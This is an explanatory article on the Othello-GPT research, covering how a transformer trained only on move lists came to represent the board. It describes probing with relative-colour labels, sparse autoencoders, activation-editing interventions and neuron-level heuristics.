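# Othello-GPT and the evidence for world representations in sequence models

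## The question, the game and the trained model

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small neural network trained to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data contained only the names of moves, with no board or rules, yet it learned to propose a legal move almost every time. The researchers could also read the board position from the numbers the network computes internally. When they edited those numbers to change one square of that position, the network's predictions changed to fit the edited board.

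Othello-GPT has the same basic design as the large language models behind chatbots, with moves in place of words. This shared design makes it relevant to an argument about language models that nobody could settle by reading their output, so it drew attention well beyond the study of board games.

### What next-word prediction can teach

A language model is trained by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers disagreed sharply over what a network can learn this way. Some held that it learns only surface statistics, meaning correlations between words, however many or subtle. Others held that it also learns something about the process behind the text, meaning the people, objects and events that made one sentence follow another.

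Andreas (2024) gives an example of the difference in the lecture *Language Models as World Models*. Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack. Janet wants to buy a top, but Penny objects that Jack already has one. The prompt stops at her words "He will...". GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, continued with "get a top", and then had Janet offer again to buy it. The continuation stays on topic and gives the next line to the right speaker, but it makes no sense to a reader keeping track of what Jack owns.

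Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a network trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to convey. Text provides only form, which they hold carries too little signal to recover that relation. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph while a very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. The octopus then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer because it has never connected any word with any object.

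A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues applied the argument to the large models of the day in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They wrote that the text these models produce is not grounded in "any model of the world". They described a language model as stitching together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, and called such a system a stochastic parrot.

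The sceptics also had experimental evidence. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test in which a network must pick the statement that an argument relies on. In one example, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the network must choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, a language model from Google, did nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that single words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the test to remove those cues, BERT did little better than guessing.

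Evidence on the other side was weaker. In one early experiment that Andreas recounts, a language model read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and a simple classifier recovered the contents of about 75% of the beakers from the model's internal numbers. Assuming that no beaker ever changes gives 63%, so the result was only suggestive. Researchers were divided. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that some model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

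This dispute involves two claims: Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, and the claim that a language model works without any model of the world. A network might keep an accurate record of who owns which top without ever linking the word "top" to a toy. In that case, the second claim would be false, but Bender and Koller's argument could still hold. The second claim is also the one that an experiment on a network's internals can test most directly.

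### Two senses of "world model"

The phrase "world model" is ambiguous. It can mean a representation of the current state of the world, or a simulator that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. The simulator sense is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards. In *World Models*, for example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) first trained a large network to model an environment and then a small controller to act using that model.

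Andreas compares the possibilities to models of the solar system. A map shows how much farther Saturn lies from the sun than Mercury does. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, also gives the date of the next eclipse. Only a full physical simulation can show what would happen if Jupiter and Mars swapped places. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey, divides the literature similarly, between internal representation and future prediction. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that researchers have reached no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is.

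The Othello work concerns the first sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all took part in it, later made this explicit in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. For Othello-GPT, the claim is therefore that the network represents the board position in a form from which an observer can reconstruct it, and uses that position to predict moves. The claim does not cover whether the network can also play out future positions.

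### What chess had shown

In a board game, the state of the world is small and exact, and the experimenter knows it at every step. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) had already used this in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a language model from scratch on as many as 200,000 chess games, in a notation that gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. This notation lets an experimenter test whether the network tracks the pieces. The experimenter gives the network the moves so far, followed by the single token f1, and the network predicts a destination for the piece on f1. If that piece is a bishop and the network predicts g1, a sideways move that a bishop cannot make, the network has failed to track the piece.

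Toshniwal and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions, each between 51 and 100 moves into a game and none from the training data. The network's first choice was a legal destination 97.7% of the time after training on 200,000 games, and 74.0% after training on 15,000. They also took as many of the network's top guesses as the piece had legal destinations, and on average about 86% of these guesses were legal. They trained a variant on games that sometimes named the type of piece moved, which let them prompt it for the location of a knight or a rook. It gave a correct square at least 99.6% of the time, though its training had included this extra information about the pieces.

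It is hard to see how a network could do this without tracking the board in some way. But Toshniwal and colleagues tested only the network's outputs. They did not look for the board in its internal numbers or check whether its predictions depended on anything found there. Some later chess work addresses a different question. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, has networks learn to output the complete position after every move, which measures how well a network design tracks a game when it is trained to do so. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would form a representation of the board without being shown one in training, and they chose a simpler game to study this.

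### Othello, in one position

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles. Li and colleagues label each tile with a letter for its row and a number for its column, so C4 lies directly below B4. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. Play ends when no legal move remains, and whoever has more discs wins.

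Every game starts with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black moves first and can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. Suppose black plays C5. The white disc on D5 now stands between black discs on C5 and E5, so it flips, and white has a single disc left, on E4. The middle of the board looks like this, with white to move:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | *legal* | black | *legal* |
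| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | *legal* |
| **F** | | | | |

White must trap a black disc between a new disc and its disc on E4. The only legal moves are C4, which traps the disc on D4; C6, which traps the one on D5 along a diagonal; and E6, which traps the one on E5.

The written record of this game so far is one entry, C5. It leaves out D5's flip to black, which is the only reason C6 is now legal. Discs flip throughout a game, some of them many times, and the record never lists the flips. The record shows which tiles are occupied, since each move fills one, but to work out the colours one has to apply the rules move by move.

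### The network and its training

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3 and its successors. A transformer works on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, such as words or pieces of words in a language model. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can place a disc (the four centre tiles are filled from the start). Each token is only an index number. A4 is the 4th item in the vocabulary and H6 is the 58th. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that the tokens refer to places.

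For each move in the game so far, the network looks up a vector of 512 numbers. Eight layers then revise these vectors one after another. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information to each move's vector from the vectors for earlier moves, but never from later ones. Each layer has eight attention heads, which can draw on different earlier moves. The layer then transforms each vector separately. The vector for a move after a given layer is called an activation, and the later experiments on Othello-GPT consist mostly of reading and changing activations. After the eighth layer, a final linear step converts the activation for the latest move into 60 scores, one per token, which the network uses to calculate the probabilities for the next move.

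All of the network's roughly 25 million adjustable weights start out random, including the 60 initial vectors. Training goes through the games position by position. At each one it compares the predicted probabilities with the move that came next and nudges the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −log p(actual next move),

which is near zero when the network gave that move a probability close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Winning never enters into it, and neither does legality, except that every move in the data happens to be legal.

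Li and colleagues trained two versions of the network on different data. The championship model learned from human games in two online collections, one of 7,605 games and one of 132,921. They pooled these games and used 80%, about 112,000, for training and the rest for validation. The synthetic model learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, with almost 3.8 million more for validation. Human games reflect plans and habits as well as rules, but the random games contain no strategy, so the synthetic model can lower its loss only by learning which moves are legal.

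### What the error rates show

At every step of every validation game, the researchers gave the network the moves so far and checked whether the next move it rated most probable was legal. An untrained copy of the network chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time. The championship model did so 5.17% of the time, or about three times in a 60-move game, and the synthetic model 0.01% of the time, or about once in 170 full-length games. Because the two training sets differ in both size and kind, this comparison can't separate the effect of having fewer games from the effect of human strategy on the championship model's error rate.

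Othello has far too many possible games for the synthetic model's 20 million training games to cover, but Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the model had simply memorised its games. They built a new training set of 20 million games in which none began with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree, the branching diagram of every possible game. A network trained on this set still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on test sequences that were not in its training data, a result that recall of whole sequences cannot produce.

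The test has other limitations. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, so, as the researchers point out, some boards from the missing quarter probably still appeared in training. They accept this because the network receives only moves, and they wanted to keep it from memorising those. The legality measure is also lenient. It checks only one guess per position, so a network could score perfectly by always finding one legal move while having a poor idea of the others. The chess model's first choices were similarly better than its full rankings.

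More fundamentally, legal play cannot prove that a network represents the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to credit this program with a model of the game. Othello has too many possible games for such a table, but a network might learn thousands of partial rules, each linking a few earlier moves to the next one. For example, after an opening on C5, C6 is a good guess for white's reply. Such rules carry over to games outside the training data, and enough of them could keep the error rate very low without the network ever representing the position. Illegal moves would not prove that a network lacks a representation of the board either, since it could represent the board correctly and misjudge which moves the rules allow. Li and colleagues therefore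 examined the network's activations. They first trained small classifiers to read the board from the activations, then edited the activations to see whether the predicted moves would change accordingly.

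## Reading the board from the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict a fact, here whether a tile is black, white or empty. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for every tile at every layer. For a D5 probe, they ran Othello-GPT on partial games, recorded its activation for the latest move, and paired each activation with the true state of D5 at that point. They trained the probe on 80% of these pairs, keeping Othello-GPT's weights fixed, and measured its error rate on the other 20%.

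A low error rate shows that the activations carry enough information to recover the tile's state. But the list of moves already determines the board, so a powerful enough classifier could work out the board by itself from a scrambled copy of that list. Its success would then be no evidence about the network. Li and colleagues therefore used small probes and ran the same probes on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

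### What the first probes found

Their simpler probe is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation and W is a 3 × 512 matrix of learned weights. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activation's 512 numbers, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The weights for "black" define a direction in activation space, and the further x lies along it, the higher the score for black.

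The nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

W₂ forms a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores. This probe can detect combinations of features that no single weighted sum can.

The error rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
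|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

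Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, and compared with that, even an untrained network looks informative. Its random weights scramble the moves without erasing them, so a probe can still detect which tiles the players have filled. An error rate of about 20% is therefore much less impressive than the 47% baseline makes it seem.

The linear probes on the synthetic model did poorly when judged against the untrained network, with an error rate that never fell below 20.4%. The nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7% on the synthetic model, but their hidden layer barely helped on the untrained network. A probe of this size evidently cannot reconstruct the board from traces of the moves without something that training added to the activations. Chance variation does not explain the differences, because no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 percentage points when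 Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

"Emergent World Representations" concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, and that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way". The second conclusion mattered beyond Othello because many researchers who study the insides of networks rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions in the space of activations. A board that only a nonlinear probe could read looked like a counterexample.

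### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found that earlier linear probes had performed poorly because of how the tiles were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model, which had learned from synthetic games. They labelled each tile mine, yours or empty from the viewpoint of the player to move. The probes' accuracy rose from 90.9% in the earliest layer to 99.6% in the best one. With black and white labels, linear probes levelled off at about 75% and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%.

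The later study tested on 1,000 held-out games, so no game contributed positions to both the training and test sets. That could happen in the original experiment, because Li and colleagues split their data by position. The untrained control is harder to interpret because it scored only about 35%, far below the more than 70% in the original experiment, for reasons that are unclear. A better baseline is the 61.8% accuracy from always guessing each tile's most common state at that point in the game.

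The opening from the previous section shows what the new labels change. After black plays C5, suppose white replies C4, which flips D4:

| Tile | After C5, white to move | After C4, black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D4 | black, yours | white, yours |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |

D5 stays black, but its relative label changes from "yours" to "mine" because the turn has passed to black. D4 changes colour but keeps the label "yours".

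A linear probe fails here because a tile's absolute colour is the product of two variables. Let s be +1 if the tile is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour is then s × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. This pattern is an exclusive-or, which depends only on whether the two inputs agree.

Suppose that the activations hold s and t as two separate directions. A linear probe prefers black to white whenever as + bt + k is positive, for some fixed numbers a, b and k. The two positions of D5 (s = t = −1, then s = t = +1) must both come out black:

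−a − b + k > 0 and a + b + k > 0

Adding these gives 2k > 0. The two positions of E4 (s = +1 and t = −1, then the reverse) must both come out white:

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0

Adding these gives 2k < 0, which contradicts the first result. No choice of weights works, however much data the probe gets. A hidden layer solves the problem with four units:

score for black = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t)

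score for white = ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s)

Black scores 2 and white scores 0 when s and t agree, and the scores swap when they differ. So the nonlinear probes could have decoded "mine" and "black to move" from the activations and combined them to compute the disc's color. The untrained control could not reveal this, because an untrained network does not represent "mine".

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each once the colours are swapped. With relative colours, a single rule covers every turn, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) points out. The network therefore has little need to store absolute colour as a further direction. If it had, the linear black-and-white probes would have worked. The paper also found that nearly every attention head in the third and fourth layers of its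 own eight-layer model draws on the moves of only one player. A linear probe could read relative colours even from a single-layer network, about as well as from the first layer of the full-size model (90.8%).

The 75% accuracy for black and white is well above guessing, but knowing where the players placed their discs is enough to explain it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes on the published model with a floor, the accuracy possible without working out any flips. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74.5%, which is below this floor. With relative colours, the linear probe scored 98.6% and closed 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. Because the move list leaves out the flips, the 92% is better evidence that the model represents the board than the raw accuracy is.

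Nanda and his coauthors also trained a linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. They scored it by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 100 for a perfect classifier. The score rose from 74.8 in the earliest layer to a peak of 97.1.

### Shared structure and illegal moves

A full set of linear probes for one layer has 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each pairing of a tile with a label, and nothing in it connects "D5 is mine" with "D4 is mine" or with "D5 is yours". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns a vector r of 52 numbers for each tile and a vector f of two numbers for each label. It also learns a map that turns the activation into a 52 × 2 grid B, and it computes

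score for a tile and a label = rᵀBf

Two numbers are enough for three labels because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the trained probe, one axis of f separates empty tiles from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours".

The 192 separate directions use 192 × 512 = 98,304 weights. The factored probe uses 64 × 52 for the tiles, 3 × 2 for the labels and 52 × 2 × 512 for the map, a total of 56,582, and still reached 99% accuracy. Lee and his coauthors also tried a standard compression method that ignores tiles and labels, to check whether any compression of the directions would have done as well. It reached only 85% with the same number of weights and needed about 50% more to reach 99%.

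The tile vectors also reflect the shape of the board. For each tile, the researchers found the tiles with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. Part of this comes from the statistics of Othello positions. When they replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, distance in rows and columns still explained 24% of the variation in similarity between tiles, compared with 54% for the real activations. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself assembles its board from tile and colour parts.

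Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, turned from the state of the board to the rules. In 800 games they replaced a real move with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the activation for that move, after the sixth layer. They used illegal moves of three types:

- a disc on an occupied tile;
- a disc on an empty tile that traps nothing;
- a move that would be legal only for the other player.

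One probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Another, which also identified the type of violation, reached 77.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Oddly, it was least accurate on moves to occupied tiles, the violation that takes the least knowledge of the board to detect. The network's training games contained no illegal moves, so these probes measure how it responds to unfamiliar input. They don't show how it avoids illegal moves when it makes predictions.

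Comparing legal moves tests more directly whether the internal board follows the rules. In 1,000 positions, Cao and his coauthors compared a move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move that leaves that disc alone. They read that disc's tile with a factored probe after each move. The difference between the probe's scores for "mine" and "yours" shifted by 14 on average between the two moves, enough to change the odds by a factor of more than a million.

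The model also generated 1,000 games, with each move drawn at random from its predicted probabilities, and 885 of these games were legal throughout. This is a harsher test than checking the top prediction, since a random draw sometimes picks an unlikely move. The predicted probabilities imply a 7.1% chance that a game includes an illegal move by move 58. This figure accumulates over the whole game, so the model gives illegal moves a far smaller probability on any one turn.

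### Looking for features without labels

Every probe so far began with labels that a researcher had chosen. A sparse autoencoder does without them. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, or features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a fixed offset. A penalty during training keeps most strengths at or near zero, so only a small part of the dictionary is active at a time. Researchers then look for what each feature responds to. In Othello they can check the features against the board, but in language models they have no known correct answers to check against.

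Early work found only 9 of 180 board features, according to the title of a 2024 research report that Cao and colleagues cite. Changes to the training later raised the count to 33. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, then trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes the best single feature for each fact, such as "D5 is mine", and averages how well these features classify. Reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered from all the features that reliably indicate some fact. Both are F1 scores from 0 to 1.

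| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The autoencoders thus recovered most of the board, but spread over features that seldom match a single tile. The gap in coverage may be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues report that the scoring software divides by 192 facts while scoring only 128, which caps an autoencoder's coverage at 0.667. If the 0.52 was calculated the same way, the corrected figure is about 0.78. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) finds that autoencoders separate compositional features more robustly than linear probes, which mainly detect whatever helps with classification.

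Karvonen and colleagues also found that the features they could interpret typically described the board relative to the player to move. This result matters more for the argument about labels. An autoencoder has no access to the labels "mine" and "yours", so the result supports relative colours without assuming them.

### What a probe leaves open

The black-and-white probes were technically sound and well controlled, but they led to a wrong conclusion about the form of the representation because the researchers had labelled the squares as a human spectator would. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of projecting one's preconceptions, and they doubt that there is a general way to avoid it. They imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation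 of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Probe accuracy can't be used to choose between these descriptions. For Othello-GPT, the relative labels are better supported because they need a simpler probe, suit the rules of the game and also appear in autoencoders, but a still more natural description could exist.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. The board might be a by-product of some other computation and have no effect on the predicted moves. Hazineh and colleagues found what seems to be an example in their one-layer network. The network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from its activations, but when they edited the board in those activations, the predictions did not change to match.

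## Editing the internal board and tracing how moves are computed

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probes read, Li and colleagues changed that board while the model was running and checked whether the predictions changed to match. Researchers call this an intervention.

### The gradient edit

In the opening from the earlier sections, black's move to C5 flips D5 to black, and white can reply with C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an experimenter wants the model to predict white's reply as if D5 were still white. The edit has four steps:

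1. Run the model on the move list up to the fourth layer and take the activation x for the latest move.
2. Apply the nonlinear probe for D5 to x and compute the loss L, which is high because the probe reads D5 as black and the target is white.
3. Compute the gradient ∂L/∂x, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 512 numbers in x. Then take a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, x' = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step. After several steps, the probe reads D5 as white.
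4. Run the next layer on the edited activation, edit the result in the same way, and continue up to the eighth layer, which produces the predictions.

The edit lowers the same loss used to train the probe, but it changes the activation instead of the probe's weights.

With D5 white, the position looks like this, with white to move:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | *legal* | |
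| **C** | | *legal* | black | |
| **D** | *legal* | black | white | |
| **E** | | white | black | *legal* |
| **F** | | | *legal* | |

C6 is no longer legal, because no black disc stands between it and E4. The white disc on D5 makes three other moves legal: B5 traps C5, D3 traps D4, and F5 traps E5. The legal replies should therefore change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. The edited board has three black discs and two white. No legal game reaches it, because Black's first move always flips a white disc, leaving four black discs and one white.

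To score an edit, Li and colleagues compare the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions. In this example, N is five. If the model's top five includes the illegal move C6 in place of the legal move F5, C6 is a false positive and F5 is a false negative, for a score of two errors. The two lists have the same length, so errors always come in pairs.

The researchers tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. Errors averaged 0.12 per case for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable boards, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. Since errors come in pairs, at least 94% of the reachable cases and 97% of the unreachable ones had no errors. The unreachable boards are the stronger evidence, because the model could not have learned responses to them from its training games. The edit also targets only the state of a tile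 and does not specify which moves should follow, so the model's later layers have to work those out.

### Where an edit works

Li and colleagues got the best results when they started editing activations at the fourth layer. In earlier layers, the model has not yet formed a reliable representation of the board. If the edits start too late, the probe decodes the new board correctly, but too few layers remain for the model to use it to make new predictions.

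The researchers edited every layer from the fourth upwards because attention can undo a single edit. In a longer game, the activations for earlier moves still carry information about the original board, and later layers use it. Once, they flipped a disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the probe's output showed its original colour again after the sixth. The edit persisted when they repeated it at later layers.

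Later work showed that a single edit can be enough if it is made at the right layer. Hazineh and colleagues took a position with two possible moves, ran their own model on one of them, and edited one layer to match the board that the other move would have produced. Edits to the middle layers shifted the model's predictions, mostly early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although linear probes read the board almost perfectly there. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona found the same pattern in a newly trained network of the same design in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026). A single linear edit worked best after the fourth or fifth layer and failed from the sixth onwards. They conclude that the network assembles a board by the middle layers and then computes legal moves from it without using the move list again.

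### Saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used their edit to show which tiles a prediction depends on. For a predicted move p, they change each tile in turn and record

saliency of the tile = probability of p before the edit − probability of p after it.

They call a board coloured by these values a latent saliency map. After black's opening move, a perfect predictor gives each of white's three legal replies a probability of 1/3. Turning D5 white makes C6 illegal, so D5's saliency for C6 is 1/3. C4 stays legal, but white now has five legal moves, so C4's probability falls to 1/5 and D5's saliency for it is 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.13. A tile can therefore have some saliency for a move without affecting whether that move is legal.

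The maps for the synthetic model highlighted almost exactly the tiles that made the predicted move legal. The maps for the championship model also highlighted many other tiles. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert moves depend on features of the whole board. Probes also misread about a tenth of the tiles in the championship model, so less precise edits could explain part of the difference.

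Changing one tile at a time can also miss tiles that matter. If a move traps discs along two lines, it stays legal when an edit breaks only one of them. If it traps several discs in a single line, only flipping the disc next to the new one makes the move illegal, because flipping any of the others still leaves a shorter line of trapped discs.

### Adding a single vector

The linear probes allow a much simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated gradient steps with one addition per layer:

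x' = x + αv

Here v is the probe's direction for the desired label, and α sets how far to push. White is to move in the example, so the edit pushes towards "D5 is mine". Over 1,000 cases, such edits averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. Edits that erased a disc by pushing towards "empty" averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. These results are stronger evidence for relative colours than probe accuracy is, because the model's later layers respond to the directions the probes found.

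Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested vector edits on a 12-layer network that they had trained on 94 million chess games. They took the square that the network rated most likely to come next and subtracted the probe's direction for the piece standing there, to remove that piece from the internal board. They then measured how much of the network's probability went to moves that were legal without the piece:

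| Edit | Probability on moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Linear probe direction | 88.8% |
| Directions from sparse autoencoders | only slightly above 41% |

Adding a random vector of the same length as the edit left the network's top move unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect came from the edit's direction, not its size. But probe edits also raised the share of probability the network gave to illegal moves from its usual 0.3% to about 11%. Edits much weaker than the chosen setting did little, and edits more than ten times as strong produced nonsense.

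The failure of the sparse autoencoders is a problem for anyone hoping to edit a model without choosing labels first. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders' features mix unrelated pieces and squares because their training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than a sensible division into chess concepts. Linear probes avoid this mixing, but a researcher has to know in advance which concepts to look for. The rules of chess supply a list of concepts, and nothing comparable exists for ordinary language.

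### What successful and failed edits can prove

The edits show that Othello-GPT's middle layers hold a board that its later layers use to predict moves. A readable board does not guarantee this, since editing the board in Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network did not change its predictions. Their four-layer network with one attention head per layer behaved much like the full-size model, so a network does not have to be large to use its board.

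Whether an edit works also depends on the game. Brodjian and colleagues trained identical networks on standard Othello and three simpler variants, then tried three kinds of edit:

- a single linear edit;
- a gradient edit;
- an "inverse map", a small network that converts a board into an activation and overwrites the original one.

Each edit's score ranges from −1, where the prediction still fits the original board, to +1, where it fits the edited one. Always guessing a tile's most common state produces errors, and the probe column shows how many of those errors a linear probe avoids.

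| Rules | Errors avoided by probe | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 97.5% | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Play next to any disc of one's own colour; discs flip | 94.7% | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Play next to any disc of one's own colour; no flips | 98.8% | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement; no flips | 100% | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The board was readable in every variant, but every simplification made it harder to edit. In the last variant, each tile only holds one colour, so the network never has to represent colour separately from the tile. Brodjian and colleagues argue that learning to predict moves leads a network to represent the full board only when no simpler summary of the moves works equally well. Standard Othello may therefore be an unusually favourable case, since its constant flips make simpler summaries hard to find.

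A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the editing method may have caused the failure. In the game where players place discs next to any of their own and nothing flips, the inverse map scored +0.86 once the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game. The earlier failure came partly from the editing method, and the network did have a board state that the researchers could set.

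These scores cover only the next move, so a successful edit alone does not show that the network would carry the change forward as a simulator would. Brodjian and colleagues could make a change last through later moves by rewriting the history.

### How the model finds the board and the moves

Empty tiles are easy to identify because a tile stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention in the first layer copies the earlier moves into the activation for the latest move. After that step alone, Nanda and colleagues' linear probe distinguished empty from occupied tiles with 98.9% accuracy.

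Colours are harder because moves flip discs. Nanda and colleagues had found directions that mark the discs flipped by the latest move. To test whether the model uses them, they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one flipped disc. In the opening, this would undo the flip of D5 and give the same edited board as before. The average number of errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The model therefore uses this information, although editing the tile's colour directly works better.

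Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model always works out the board before the moves by comparing the layers at which each first became correct. To track the moves, they applied the model's final linear step to the activations after each layer, which shows what it would predict if it stopped there. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern persisted when only the tiles that made the moves legal had to be correct.

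Othello-GPT still uses its internal board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30 at every layer, the average error count was 0.112, against 1.988 without an edit. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model might rely only on surface statistics at this stage, because their single-layer edits worked less well there. The model may have shortcuts that don't need the whole board, since most tiles are full and a larger share of the empty ones are legal moves. Perhaps it uses the board to refine the guesses those shortcuts produce.

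### A bag of heuristics

Some of these rules are visible in individual neurons. Each layer of Othello-GPT contains 2,048 neurons, units that each compute one number from the activation and add a fixed vector to it in proportion to that number. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, traced one neuron in the second layer that follows a rule about a single line of tiles:

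If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The rule captures how a disc played at A4 often traps the line below it. The trapped discs take the colour of the player who has just moved, so they are "yours" from the next player's viewpoint. But the neuron's output does not depend on the colours of B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

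Other neurons help turn the board into moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for each tile. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons tied to a single move covered 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Some neurons responded to the move number, which helps because corners, for example, are never legal in the first few moves. The researchers' best guess was that the model computes the board with many independent rules of thumb, although they could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them.

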